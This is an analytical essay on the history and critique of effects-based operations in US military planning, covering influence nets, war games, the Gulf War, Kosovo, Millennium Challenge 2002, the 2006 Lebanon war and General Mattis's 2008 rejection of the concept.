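The command did this work through two linked processes. In system-of-systems analysis (SoSA), analysts divided a country into six systems: political, military, economic, social, information and infrastructure. Within each system they identified nodes (people, places or physical things) and the links between them, such as a cable, a chain of command or a friendship. In operational net assessment (ONA), analysts would use the results to build a shared body of knowledge before a crisis and keep it up to date. This knowledge connected each desired effect to the nodes that might bring it about, the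 actions that might affect those nodes and the resources for each action.

Mapping a system quickly gets harder as the number of nodes grows. A map with 100 nodes has 4,950 possible pairs, and the analysts must decide which pairs have a link and what each link does. An engineer can trace a cable and calculate the effect of cutting it, but nobody can inspect the link between a president and his brother-in-law in this way, and that link may change within a week. ONA and SoSA put both kinds of link on the same map, which made the analysts' knowledge look more uniform than it was.

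The search for key nodes, or "centres of gravity" in military language, also had a logical problem. Davis noticed that speakers often seemed to use the term for whatever would bring down the adversary if attacked successfully. Under that definition, no failed attack can count against the theory, because planners can always say they picked the wrong node. He added that some enemies have no such node. North Korea drew much of its support from outside its borders, and future opponents could spread out their supplies and command posts.

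### Influence nets and the CAST rule

Some planners used influence nets to estimate which action was most likely to work, which a map of nodes and links does not show. An influence net is a simplified Bayesian network in which experts rate how strongly each event promotes or inhibits another. Rosen and Smith, in *Influencing Global Situations*, present it as a way for analysts to jointly investigate how people and organisations make decisions in a crisis. Their software, the Situation Influence Assessment Module, let specialists describe the strength of an influence in words and converted the words into numbers.

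Influence nets were attractive in practice because they need far fewer inputs than ordinary Bayesian networks. For an event with ten possible causes, an ordinary Bayesian network needs 1,024 probabilities, while an influence net needs only 21 numbers: two for each cause and one for the event itself. *Transforming Timed Influence Nets into Time Sliced Bayesian Networks* (Haider and Zaidi, 2004) recommends the method for cases where no data exist to estimate the probabilities, and gives human reactions and beliefs as an example.

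Each node is a statement that may be true or false, and each arrow from a cause to an effect has two strengths between −1 and 1. The strength h applies if the cause is true, and g applies if the cause is false. A positive value makes the effect more likely, and a negative value makes it less likely. Each node with causes also has a baseline probability, b, which is the expert's estimate of how likely the statement is, ignoring these influences. If the expert has no opinion, the baseline is 0.5.

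A rule called CAST, short for "causal strength", turns these numbers into conditional probabilities. Researchers at George Mason University devised it in 1994, and Levis (2010), in *Computational Modeling of Cultural Dimensions in Adversary Organizations*, gives its mathematics. For each combination of true and false causes, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Take h for every cause that is true and g for every cause that is false.
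2. Multiply together (1 − strength) for all the promoting influences. Call the result U, or 1 if there are none.
3. Do the same for the inhibiting influences, ignoring their minus signs. Call the result V, or 1 if there are none.
4. Calculate the net influence, H = (V − U) ÷ (the larger of U and V).
5. If H is positive, the probability is b + H × (1 − b). If H is negative, it is b × (1 − |H|), where |H| is H without its minus sign.

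A positive H closes part of the gap between the baseline and certainty. Two promoting influences of 0.5 give a net influence of 0.75, because the second closes half of the gap the first leaves.

Take the node "the enemy's leaders decide to withdraw", with a baseline of 0.4 and two causes. One is an attack that cuts off the capital's electricity. The experts think it would promote withdrawal (h = 0.6) and that its absence would make withdrawal a little less likely (g = −0.2). The other cause is television footage of civilian casualties, which they expect to stiffen resistance (h = −0.5). They think its absence makes no difference (g = 0). With both causes present, U is 0.4 and V is 0.5, so H = 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 and the probability is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. The rule gives these results for the four combinations:

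| Power cut | Casualty footage | Net influence (H) | Probability of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| No | Yes | −0.6 | 0.16 |
| No | No | −0.2 | 0.32 |

To compare plans, the program weights these figures by the probabilities of the causes. If the footage has an even chance of appearing whatever the planner does, cutting the power raises the probability of withdrawal from 0.24 to 0.64. The case for the attack looks strong, but it is sensitive to the experts' ratings. If they had rated the effect of the footage at −0.7 instead of −0.5, the net influence with both causes present would be negative, and the probability of withdrawal in that case would be 0.30 instead of 0.52. Few people could say with confidence which rating is right, or describe an observation that would settle it.

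The shortcut can also break the rules of probability, as Levis acknowledges earlier influence nets did. Suppose, in the example, that the power cut and the footage each have an even chance of happening, independently. The overall probability of withdrawal is then the average of the four probabilities in the table, which is 0.44. If the baseline of 0.4 is also the overall probability, as it is in the revised theory that Levis sets out, the net contradicts itself. The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in the experts' ratings. The revised theory requires the numbers to agree and relaxes the older assumption that causes act independently, but it cannot supply the missing knowledge about the leaders.

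### The influence net in two war games

In 2000 and 2001 the Naval War College let a team from George Mason University try the method in Global, its large annual war game. Their program, CAESAR II/EB, combined an influence net with a model of timing, so it could show how the probability of an effect might change from day to day. *Modeling Support of Effects-Based Operations in War Games* (Wagenhals and Levis, 2002) describes what happened.

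The 2001 battle plan listed six effects that Blue, the coalition, wanted to achieve against Red, an aggressor in its region. One was that Red would decide against further aggression. The team worked backwards from that decision to the beliefs behind it, and from those beliefs to actions Blue could take. These actions included the threat of sanctions, United Nations resolutions, messages to persuade Red that the coalition was willing to fight, and the movement of troops into the region.

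In the net, the probability that Red would decide against aggression started at 0.25. Information operations alone raised it to 0.48, and the full set of actions raised it to 0.87. In the timing model, if Blue took its information actions on days 3, 8 and 12, their effect did not reach full strength until day 25. Even a planner who didn't believe the figures could see reason to expect that messages alone would probably not be enough and that results would not come quickly, and the staff could use the diagram to debate the plan.

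The team learned in 2000 that the program was of little use unless the planners had it from the beginning. In 2001 it joined months before the game and built four models of the whole battle plan, each taking three to five days to build and analyse. During the game, the team sat with a group of specialists on Red and built six smaller models to answer urgent questions. The group's leader set the day's questions at eight in the morning, and the team aimed to post the answers by half past one.

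Wagenhals and Levis conclude that the games verified the value of the approach, but their account shows only that a trained team could build influence nets fast enough to take part, and that the nets helped planners organise their thinking. Wagenhals and Levis do not report whether the Red players decided as the nets predicted, so the games provide little evidence that 0.87 was a better estimate than 0.6.

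It was also unclear whether the commanders always used the results. They had more information than they could absorb, and most did not yet ask for this kind of analysis. Direct recommendations from the specialist group's leader reached them more effectively.

Perhaps more seriously, the team was too small to follow the game and update the planning models as events unfolded. The software had a related weakness, in that it performed worst when an opponent did something unexpected. Haider and Zaidi wrote in 2004 that timed influence nets had no general way to take in new evidence while a plan was under way, and they proposed converting them into a more flexible kind of Bayesian network to fix this.

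### What the bombing achieved in the Gulf War

The Gulf War gives a fuller test, because analysts afterwards compared the planned effects with the results. Davis adapted the following comparison from the US Air Force's official survey of the campaign:

| Target | Planned effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Air defences | Early control of the air; suppression of medium- and high-altitude defences | Network broken up; low-altitude guns and missiles survived; Iraqi air force did not engage and later fled to Iran |
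| Electricity and oil | Shutdown of the national grid with minimal long-term damage; no fuel for the army | Rapid shutdown of the grid with some unintended damage; refining down 94%; 20% of fuels and lubricants destroyed |
| Leadership and communications | Disruption of the government; isolation of Saddam Hussein from the people and troops | Unknown disruption; leadership survived; telecommunications much reduced but not cut |
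| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and Scud missiles | Destruction of the weapons and their production; long-term end to the nuclear programme; no use of the weapons | Only some chemical weapons destroyed, though Iraq did not use them; nuclear programme merely "inconvenienced"; missile launches somewhat reduced |
| Railways and bridges | No supplies to Iraqi forces in and around Kuwait | All bridges destroyed, but Iraqis found ways round; short-term effects |
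| Republican Guard and other ground forces | Destruction of the Guard; ground forces at half effectiveness before the land offensive | Much less effect on the Guard than intended, though it was arguably immobilised; front-line units lost half their strength or much of their morale |

The grid comes closest to a clean success. It was a physical network whose workings engineers understood, and it shut down quickly, but the attackers also did some damage they had wanted to avoid.

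The bridges were just as physical, and the bombers destroyed all of them, but supplies still got through because Iraqis found other ways across. A bridge by itself is a closed system, meaning that it cannot draw on outside resources to change, but an army that needs to cross the river has many such resources. Whether the closed-system label fits therefore depends on what the planner includes in the system.

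The bombing of Iraq's weapons programmes failed for a different reason. Davis includes the programmes in a list of major intelligence failures, because the United States did not discover their extent until after the war. The planners could not bomb sites they did not know about. Even careful estimates of the strength of each influence would not have corrected for boxes missing from the diagram.

Planners could not reliably predict how this part of the campaign would affect the leadership, and they had no good way to check their predictions afterwards. Analysts could measure the loss of telephone lines but not how much it had hampered the government. Saddam Hussein stayed in power, although Davis notes that the war ended with an expectation that Iraqis would overthrow him.

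The record is mixed, and it is hard to say how much credit effects-based planning deserves. The coalition won quickly, and Deptula regards the approach as the fundamental basis of that success. But the coalition also had stealth aircraft, precise bombs and overwhelming numbers. Davis remarks that American resources were so massive that the coalition attacked virtually every kind of target, so the debate over which ones mattered most was moot. With so many kinds of target attacked, the coalition would have won even if its planners had been wrong about the centre of gravity.

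### Kosovo and the forecast about Milosevic

In 1999, NATO bombed Serbia to stop Serbia's campaign in Kosovo. Success depended on a decision by one man, the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic. According to Davis, most accounts agree that the highest NATO officials nearly all expected him to give in almost immediately, but he held out for 78 days.

These officials had large intelligence services and years of experience dealing with him. Their agreement did not show that they were right, and averaging their opinions would have produced the same mistake and made it look more authoritative.

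Advocates of EBO can fairly object that Kosovo was not a test of their method. Many air force generals were unhappy with the campaign, which political leaders restricted, and some doubted that it would force Milosevic to concede. Davis agrees that NATO used its long-range weapons inefficiently for most of the war. But the objection is a better defense of the theory of targeting than of the hope of predicting what leaders will do. Davis also cites the view of General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in the war, that such restrictions are inherent in modern war. A method that works only without them would rarely work for a coalition of democracies.

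Milosevic eventually gave in, and nobody knows exactly why. The bombing had become more effective, NATO appeared to be preparing a ground invasion, and political trouble was growing in Serbia. Davis suggests that exhaustion after weeks of tension may also have played a part. An influence net could include an arrow for each of these factors. But analysts could not infer the strength of any arrow from the outcome, because the factors were all present at once and the war happened only once.

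### Millennium Challenge 2002

Joint Forces Command tested its ideas in the summer of 2002, in an exercise called Millennium Challenge. It lasted three weeks, cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people, some in the field and others at computers. Blue, the American side, had an operational net assessment of its opponent, a fictional Persian Gulf power. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the Red force. Davis had mentioned him the year before as an officer who spread the study of complex adaptive systems among the Marines.

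When Blue sent an ultimatum, Van Riper took it to mean an attack was coming and struck first, with a barrage of missiles and a swarm of small boats. In the computer simulation he sank more than a dozen ships, including an aircraft carrier. By his account, Blue had expected that destroying Red's main communications would force its commanders to use satellite and mobile phones, which Blue could monitor. Red sent its orders by motorcycle courier instead.

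The exercise's controllers refloated the fleet and carried on. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the decision, saying that stopping on the first day would have wasted the rest of the experiment. This was reasonable, since thousands of troops were waiting to try out other things. But the controllers also began to restrict what Red could do. They told Van Riper to switch on radars so that Blue could destroy them, and not to shoot at aircraft bringing Blue's troops ashore. He gave up his command in protest. Joint Forces Command later acknowledged in its own report that the restrictions had eventually left the outcome scripted.

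One simulated attack cannot show that effects-based planning fails. A simulation may be wrong about how well ships would defend themselves against missiles and boats, and a Blue commander with no influence nets or net assessments might have lost the same fleet. Red's use of couriers is stronger evidence against the method. Blue's causal chain ran from broken cables to phone calls to intercepted orders. It depended on Red switching to phones, the option that suited Blue, and Red had no reason to do so. We can learn almost nothing from Blue's eventual victory, because the controllers had removed Red's freedom to adapt, which most needed testing. General Mattis later cited Israel's war with Hezbollah, fought four years after the exercise, in his case for dropping EBO.

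### Prediction and adaptation

Davis had offered an explanation for this kind of trouble in 2001, before Millennium Challenge. He argued that war generally occurs in a complex adaptive system, whose parties change their behaviour in response to events and to one another. Under some conditions, such a system is effectively unpredictable. People still tend to feel that their actions will "surely" have the intended consequences, perhaps because they seldom check their past predictions.

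Part of the difficulty is that the parties keep making new assessments and decisions, which an observer sees late and indirectly, if at all. Small events can also have large consequences. Davis's example is an airborne unit that reaches a bridge five minutes too late because the wind has slowed its aircraft. The order of events can matter for human decisions too, but in ways that are hard to turn into a rule, since people say about equally often that a leader will be won over by the first persuasive argument he or she hears and by the last.

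More data would not necessarily help. Davis points out that individuals do not behave consistently even in what appear to be the same circumstances. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the reasoning of President Kennedy and his advisers shifted from day to day with fatigue, the order of events and the vividness of particular images. An influence net that gave each influence on Kennedy a fixed strength would have represented his reasoning as more consistent than it was.

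Davis still thought planners should use models. He thought the EBO movement had asked the right question and that traditional models of war ignored morale and decision-making. In his view, leaving out a factor because it is hard to measure amounts to assuming it has no effect. He wanted models that treated uncertainty openly, and he recommended exploring many possible assumptions rather than relying on a single best estimate.

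He also distinguished closed target systems from those that can draw on outside resources to change. He made a second distinction between systems that have only the alternatives their designers built in, like a network that switches to a backup centre, and systems that can invent new ones. Deptula could find the backups for Iraq's air defence centres in a report, but Van Riper improvised his use of couriers, so a planner would have had to think of it before Red did.

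For the second kind of opponent, Davis trusted adaptation more than prediction. Commanders should expect a plan to go wrong in ways the analysis missed, watch events and keep the means to change course. A model can still help them decide what to watch for. But on this view, a planner who has calculated a 0.87 chance of success should put at least as much effort into preparing for failure, and should not assume that the true chance of failure is 0.13.

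## The 2008 rejection by US Joint Forces Command and the replies to it

General James Mattis took over Joint Forces Command in November 2007, five years after Millennium Challenge. On 14 August 2008 he sent his staff a two-page memorandum with five pages of guidance attached. Mattis wrote that from that day the command would no longer "use, sponsor, or export" the terms and concepts of effects-based operations, operational net assessment or system-of-systems analysis in its training, doctrine development or support for officers' education.

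Mattis had held this view since at least 2005. That year Paul Van Riper, who had commanded the Red force in Millennium Challenge, sent Army and Marine leaders an email that singled out EBO as the worst of the "vacuous slogans" then in circulation. Mattis, then head of the Marine Corps's combat development command, replied that he disagreed with nothing in it. John Correll recounts the exchange in *The Assault on EBO* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) and presents the 2008 order as the end of a long campaign by advocates of ground forces. Mattis described his guidance as the result of a thorough evaluation, but he was not neutral beforehand. His evidence should be checked for that reason, though his earlier opposition does not bear on whether he was right.

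### What the order covered

Mattis could bind only his own command and had no authority over joint doctrine, the official guidance that all the US armed services share. Its two main publications on the subject, Joint Publication 3-0 on operations and Joint Publication 5-0 on planning, remained in force, and both used the word "effects" for desired outcomes. Mattis told his staff to treat them as authoritative, though he wanted later editions to fit his guidance. According to Correll, the Joint Staff in Washington tacitly supported him by remarking that most of EBO had never entered joint doctrine.

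Mattis also kept several practices that EBO had encouraged. Planners could still use nodal analysis to choose targets, for example when working out how to shut down a railway. They could also still check at intervals whether an operation was making progress, and study a society's history, culture and politics. He credited EBO with making planners think through the possible consequences of their actions and with improving the assessment of attacks, which had often been limited to counting the damage.

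The guidance was less clear about what should happen to the rest of EBO. Mattis called its underlying principles "fundamentally flawed" but wanted to keep the useful parts of effects-based thinking. In *Maligned and misunderstood* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009), Jeffrey Hukill, a retired lieutenant colonel who had taught at the Air Force's doctrine centre, asked whether the aim was to remove all effects-based thinking or only the misconceptions about it. He observed that both supporters and opponents of EBO could use the guidance to support their case.

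### The nine charges

The guidance lists nine faults of EBO. Mattis did not claim to have found them himself. He attributed them to the Army, the Marine Corps and other observers, and his footnote cites an Army doctrine update from 2007 and slides from a Marine Corps conference held in 2005. He gave them in a single list, but they concern three different things:

| Subject | Charges against EBO |
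|---|---|
| Prediction | Assumes a level of predictability that nobody can achieve; cannot correctly anticipate the reactions of complex systems such as leaderships and societies; requires an unattainable level of knowledge of the enemy; discounts human qualities such as passion, imagination and willpower |
| Organisation | Too prescriptive and overengineered; encourages centralisation and micromanagement; puts staffs in charge instead of commanders; fails to give subordinates clear and timely direction |
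| Language | Uses confusing terms that are difficult to understand |

Only the four charges about prediction bear directly on causal models. Micromanagement, one of the other five, neither requires a causal model nor follows from having one. If those five had been the only charges, a command could have kept EBO by managing better and simplifying its terminology.

The organisational criticisms apply indirectly, to some extent, because a large causal model needs many inputs. Mattis complained of a "counterproductive information appetite" in American headquarters. A staff that must fill in hundreds of nodes and links will keep asking its subordinates for information, and it may put off a decision until the answers arrive. These are drawbacks even when the model is accurate.

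### Whether anyone can predict the outcome

Mattis's central claim is that nobody can accurately predict the outcome of an action in war. He gives two main reasons, one much better than the other.

The claim that war has an infinite number of variables is the weaker reason for rejecting effects-based operations, because many things with more variables than anyone could list are still predictable. An insurer knows almost nothing about what will distract each of a million drivers next year, but can still forecast roughly how many will crash, because most of the unknown influences cancel out across so many people. War planners often can't use this method because they have to predict a single decision by a small group of leaders, and the unknown influences on one decision don't cancel out in the same way.

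The better reason is that the enemy has free will and is trying to win. An enemy who guesses what the planner expects can look for a response the planner left out, whereas drivers do not study the insurer's forecast in order to prove it wrong.

Mattis drew this part of his case largely from two Australian officers, Brigadier Justin Kelly and Lieutenant Colonel David Kilcullen. In *Chaos versus Predictability*, Kelly and Kilcullen (2004) start from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's view that war is a free and creative act resting on a clash of wills. They do not object to seeking effects, since they accept that armies use violence to produce physical, cognitive and emotional responses in an opponent, but they doubt that those effects can be foreseen. They argue that chaos makes war a complex adaptive system rather than a closed one. Mattis cites them when he calls it an illusion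 that planners can predict, let alone manage, the second- and third-order consequences of military action.

Later consequences are harder to predict because errors compound. If a planner predicts the direct result of an action correctly 80% of the time, and predicts each further step equally well when the previous one was right, the planner will get three steps in a row right only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). In an adaptive system, accuracy probably also falls at each step, since the other side has had longer to react.

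But this calculation is itself a small causal model, and it gives a sensible warning. Mattis's argument is very strong against a planner who promises a result, but it doesn't by itself defeat one who puts the chance of success at 0.5. For that, a critic has to show that 0.5 is no better founded than 0.2 or 0.8. Critics can often do so, as with the rating for television footage of casualties in the earlier influence net, but they have to make the case for each kind of estimate, because it doesn't follow from the fact that war is uncertain.

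Kelly and Kilcullen were also more cautious than General Mattis, who quoted them. In the sentence he quoted, they call the aspirations of EBO's supporters laudable but write that these aspirations "may not be achievable", particularly in land warfare. A reply in the Australian Army Journal's *Letters and Commentary* accepted their article as a timely reminder of EBO's limits, especially in conventional warfare, but disputed other points.

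Mattis needed prediction too. He wanted orders that connect ways and means to "achievable ends", and calling an end achievable means forecasting that someone can achieve it. His answer was feedback, because subordinates who understand the purpose of an operation can change course when the forecast fails. The dispute is therefore narrower than his guidance makes it appear, and concerns how far ahead to forecast and how much to rely on the result.

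### Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon

The guidance mentions several wars but discusses only the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah at any length. On 12 July of that year, fighters from Hezbollah, an armed Lebanese movement backed by Iran and Syria, crossed into Israel, killed three soldiers and captured two. Israel responded with an air campaign and, later, limited ground attacks. Hezbollah fired nearly 4,000 rockets into Israel in just over a month and kept firing until the ceasefire. Mattis wrote that various assessments, three of which he cited, had found overreliance on EBO to be one of the primary reasons for Israel's defeat.

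The study he quotes most is *We Were Caught Unprepared* (Matthews, 2008), by a historian at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute. It contains strong evidence for the criticism that EBO underestimates an adaptive enemy. Hezbollah had spent six years preparing for the kind of attack Israel launched. It expected Israel to strike at the connections between its parts and at a few vital assets, so it organised its fighters into nearly independent cells and avoided having any vital assets. It stored weapons in almost 600 bunkers, but each unit could use only three, and no single commander knew where all the bunkers were.

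In fault-tree terms, Hezbollah had removed the small cut sets, meaning the small groups of failures that would be enough to stop its rockets. If 20 rocket teams rely on one headquarters, an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying it has a 90% chance of stopping all the rockets. If the teams can fight alone, and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all 20 is about 12%.

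Hezbollah also corrupted Israel's intelligence. It dug decoy bunkers where Israeli drones could see them, and it turned some of Israel's agents and fed back false reports, so Israeli target lists included important positions that did not exist. A planner who carefully updated a model on this evidence would have become more confident and less accurate. Hezbollah went further than Red did with its couriers in Millennium Challenge, because Red improvised those after the exercise began, while Hezbollah had organized itself around its opponent's method years in advance.

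Other evidence from the same war counts against the claim that prediction was impossible. The Israeli scholar Avi Kober, whose article *The Israel Defense Forces in the Second Lebanon War* (2008) Mattis also cites, reports that one month before the war the head of Israel's air force warned during an exercise that the air force would hit no more than 1 to 3% of Hezbollah's short-range rockets. Two years earlier, another exercise had found that applying "leverages and effects" did not make Hezbollah acknowledge within a few days that it was in trouble. The army concluded that it should improve the leverages and effects. In both cases someone had made a useful forecast, and commanders used it badly.

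The air force's record also differed by type of target. It had good intelligence on Hezbollah's long-range launchers and destroyed most of them in 35 minutes on the second night. It did not know exactly where the short-range rockets were, and it attacked everything on its target list in four days while thousands of these rockets remained. Forecasts of physical effects could be badly wrong too. The attacks on the long-range launchers killed 53 Lebanese civilians, about a tenth of the number the air force's analysts had predicted.

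### How far the doctrine was to blame

In April 2006, three months before the war, Dan Halutz, the chief of Israel's general staff, signed a new military doctrine. It combined EBO with Systemic Operational Design, a planning method whose inventor, Shimon Naveh, borrowed terms from postmodern French philosophy, literary theory and architecture. Ron Tira, a reserve officer who planned air campaigns, told Matthews that many experienced officers did not understand more than half of the document's 170 pages.

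Tira's remarks support the charge about language, but Mattis used them loosely. The guidance quotes Tira's assessment that the "EBO" terminology was "too complicated, vain" and incomprehensible to thousands of officers. Mattis added the word "EBO"; Tira was talking about the whole doctrine, in which he said the borders between EBO and Naveh's method had become blurred. Mattis also called it the "(EBO) doctrine" when introducing Major General Amiram Levin's criticism of it as a "completely mistaken concept". Some of the confusion that Mattis blamed on EBO, an American idea, probably came from Naveh's method.

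Tira gave the example of field commanders who were ordered to make the enemy "incoherent" or to make it feel "chased down", and who could not tell what to do or how well they were doing. Someone building a causal model has the same problem with such phrases, because nobody can put a meaningful probability on "the enemy feels chased down" without first saying what would count as its happening.

The three assessments differ widely in how much they blame EBO. The third is the final report of the Winograd Commission (2008), which the Israeli government set up to investigate the war.

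| Assessment | Main causes of the failure | Place of EBO |
|---|---|---|
| Matthews | A doctrine that favoured air power; ground forces unready for a conventional war | A major cause, as part of the doctrine |
| Kober | Nine causes, including fear of casualties, years of policing duty, faith in technology, poor logistics and inexperienced political leaders | A short passage on Israeli officers' imitation of American ideas |
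| Winograd Commission | No clear choice of strategy; poor preparation; failures by the high command and ground forces | No mention in the published summary of its final report |

Even Matthews concludes that the results do not call for an indictment of EBO itself. In his view, they show that it cannot work without ground manoeuvre. His objection is to relying on one kind of force, and it would apply equally to an air campaign planned without causal diagrams. *Thinking Critically*, an essay on his study in The Strategy Bridge, argues that he concentrates too much on Israel's adoption of EBO.

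Kober thinks EBO drew Israeli commanders away from the simple idea of centres of gravity. This is hard to reconcile with the American version, because Warden had built his theory on attacking those centres. Either Israel had adopted something different from what Warden and Deptula taught, or "effects-based" had become too loose a label to identify any one method. In both cases, Lebanon is a weaker test of the original idea.

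The Winograd Commission saw the basic failure as one of strategy. Israel could have struck a short, hard blow, mainly from a distance, or mounted a large ground operation to clear southern Lebanon. It went to war without choosing between them and then put off the choice for weeks. The ground offensive began too close to a ceasefire to succeed. The commission praised the air force's achievements but criticised senior officers and politicians for a "baseless hope" that air power could decide the war.

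In *A Misapplied and Overextended Example*, Henriksen (2012) checked Mattis's three sources and concluded that the war was a poor basis for condemning EBO. Henriksen, a Norwegian air force major then working at the US Air Force Research Institute, argues that a country that does not know what it wants from a war will do badly with any military concept. Lambeth (2012) likewise blames ill-founded decisions at the highest level and initial goals that no acceptable mix of forces could have achieved.

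Henriksen also interviewed three Israeli generals, who mostly agreed with him. Giora Eiland, who had headed the National Security Council until shortly before the war, told him that EBO was not the problem. Halutz denied that Israel had adopted EBO at all, saying it had only developed parts of the idea for its own needs. Eyal Ben-Reuven, deputy head of the command that fought in Lebanon, blamed the prime minister, the defence minister and Halutz. All three were well informed, but two had a stake in the answer. Halutz had signed the doctrine, and Ben-Reuven had prepared a large ground operation that his superiors did not launch.

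Henriksen's main argument also raises a problem for EBO's supporters, who recommend the approach because it makes planners begin with the outcome they want. If Israel's leaders went to war without deciding on an outcome, either they were not practising EBO, in which case the war is little evidence for or against it, or they were, and it failed to produce the first thing its supporters expect of it.

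The effects of the doctrine are also hard to separate from those of the army's poor state. Some reserve tank crews had gone years without proper training, partly because soldiers had spent so long policing the Palestinian territories, which began in 1987, long before the new doctrine. But Kober traces cuts in the army's budget to the priority on air power, and Tira told Matthews that the lack of training for large units was deliberate, because the doctrine's supporters saw no role for anything bigger than a brigade. Faith in precise firepower thus helped shape the plan and helped weaken the troops who had to fight when it failed. Halutz had held that faith since at least 2001, when he told a defence college audience that Israel should part with the concept of a land battle, so he would probably have preferred an air campaign in 2006 under any doctrine.

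Only one of Mattis's three sources therefore supports his claim that EBO was a primary cause of the defeat, and it does so with qualifications. Hezbollah's preparations are better evidence for his case than the verdicts he cited, but he mentioned them only in passing, when he compared EBO to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940.

### Did Mattis condemn a distortion?

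The most common reply was that Mattis had attacked a version of EBO that its inventors would not recognise. Hukill writes that the original idea never required complete knowledge of the enemy or promised complete predictability. In his account, Joint Forces Command added that requirement and that promise when it combined EBO with ONA and SoSA, over strenuous objections from the Air Force. He accuses SoSA's designers of failing to distinguish two kinds of complexity. A system can be structurally complex because it has many parts, like a large power grid, or interactively complex because its parts respond to one another. More detailed mapping helps with structural complexity but may do little for interactive complexity.

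Correll quotes Deptula making a similar complaint, that the command's staff had turned EBO into a checklist of dozens of steps, contrary to the essence of the approach. Even Van Riper partly agreed. He thought Warden and Deptula had been right to ask targeting officers to attack systems instead of individual targets, and that the command's version of EBO had done the most damage to operational thinking.

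The reply is largely correct as history, but it is less damaging to Mattis than its supporters suppose. He was instructing the command that had produced the distorted version, and it was reasonable for him to end its use there. If the reply is right, his mistake was to reject the underlying principles too, without judging the Air Force's version separately.

Hukill's evidence for what EBO originally meant is also weaker than it looks. He relies on official doctrine because it is authoritative, but he acknowledges that Air Force doctrine did not explain EBO well until 2004, and joint doctrine not until 2006. People had been advocating EBO since the early 1990s, each with their own interpretation. The careful statements he quotes, such as the Air Force's admission that predicting outcomes "can never be a perfect science", come from after Millennium Challenge, so they can't establish what everyone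 had meant from the start.

Appealing to an original idea can also protect it from contrary evidence. One reader of Small Wars Journal's *And the EBO beat (debate) goes on* (2008) quoted a complaint that supporters credit EBO with every success and dismiss every failure as EBO done poorly. Davis had noticed the same habit in discussions of centres of gravity. To answer the complaint, supporters would have to say in advance what result of a properly run effects-based operation would count against the method.

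The defence also narrows EBO. Hukill's version asks commanders to think a problem through before acting, connect their actions to the outcome they want, and check whether the actions are working. Mattis would have objected to very little of this. But it is advice on how to think, and a planner can follow all of it without assigning probabilities or mapping an enemy's society. A more modest EBO is less open to Mattis's criticism, but it also offers less support to anyone who wants to calculate the chance that an enemy leader will back down.

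### Did combat prove the method?

Other defenders argued that EBO had worked in past wars. Two Air Force colonels, Paul Carpenter and William Andrews, answered Van Riper in an exchange published in January 2009 by *Joint Force Quarterly*, a US military journal. They agreed that Joint Forces Command had spoiled the concept by promising unattainable predictability, but in the extract printed by Small Wars Journal they called EBO "combat proven" and credited it with the success of the air campaigns over Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999. *Improvisation Won't Do It*, a 2008 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, adds the opening phase of the war in Afghanistan in 2001 to these examples.

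The Gulf War is the best of these examples, though the earlier results were mixed and the coalition had more force than it needed. Kosovo is a poor example because EBO's advocates cannot both excuse the campaign because political leaders restricted it and count it as proof of the method. In Afghanistan, as Deptula himself stressed, air and ground forces worked together, so the quick defeat of the Taliban government does not show how much the choice of targets contributed.

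Mattis also gave no standard for success when he wrote that precision strikes alone had proved ineffective in 1991, in 1999 and in the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003. Carpenter and Andrews asked what standard he was using. The two sides could draw opposite lessons from the same wars because neither had fixed a measure of success beforehand. The 1991 campaign succeeded if the measure is whether Iraq's air defences stopped working as a network, but failed if the measure is whether bombing removed the need for a ground war.

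Mattis counted the 2003 invasion of Iraq among the cases that discredited EBO, but the editorial presents it as a case for EBO, because the American commander, Tommy Franks, planned for the main combat phase and not for what would follow. Airmen argued that an effects-based approach would have made planners decide what outcome they wanted and consider what it would take to reach it. This is plausible and doesn't depend on precise forecasts, since a planner can notice that a diagram stops at the fall of the government without estimating any probabilities. Still, nobody can know whether thinking this way would have changed the plan.

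People who had used EBO disagreed about its value too. In Armed Forces Journal's *Live on, EBO* (2009), an officer who had worked with it on the Pacific Command staff in 2003 considered it critical to success. Bill Moore, whose comment appears with the memorandum in Small Wars Journal's *Assessment of Effects Based Operations* (2008), had high hopes for EBO until he was trained in it. He noticed that everyone assumed their own actions were creating the effects they saw. He thought the same error lay behind attempts to defeat insurgencies by killing or capturing a few important people, as if an insurgency were a simple system like a power grid. His point about attribution is more useful than either man's general verdict, because a staff that takes credit for every good result will believe its model is working whether or not it is.

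Much of the debate was also about money and status. Army and Marine critics feared that EBO would move budgets towards air power, and airmen suspected that Mattis wanted to keep ground forces dominant. Deptula compared the order to book burning. Both sides' suspicions may well have been justified. Matthews wrote for an Army institute, Henriksen and Hukill were at an Air Force one, and each reached a conclusion that suited the service hosting him. But their motives are not evidence about whether Hezbollah's cells depended on one another or whether bombing could have found the rockets.

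### What became of "effects" in US doctrine

Effects remained part of American planning after the order. The joint publications that Mattis left in place told commanders to describe the conditions they wanted to create and to connect tasks to them. In the passages that Hukill quotes, Joint Publication 5-0 warns that effects on political and social systems are harder to create, predict and measure than effects on military ones, and that indirect effects are often difficult to foresee. Mattis held a similar view, so he could endorse the publications while rejecting EBO.

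The Army had already concluded in 2007 that EBO had no place in its doctrine, and its operations manual of February 2008 rejected the more mechanistic parts of the approach. But the same manual described effects as useful in joint planning and compatible with giving subordinates freedom to act. The counterinsurgency manual that Mattis recommended as a better guide to planning calls for systems thinking, which it defines as understanding how the parts of an insurgency and its surroundings are connected. His alternative therefore kept the idea of the enemy as a system, but not the software or the promise of prediction.

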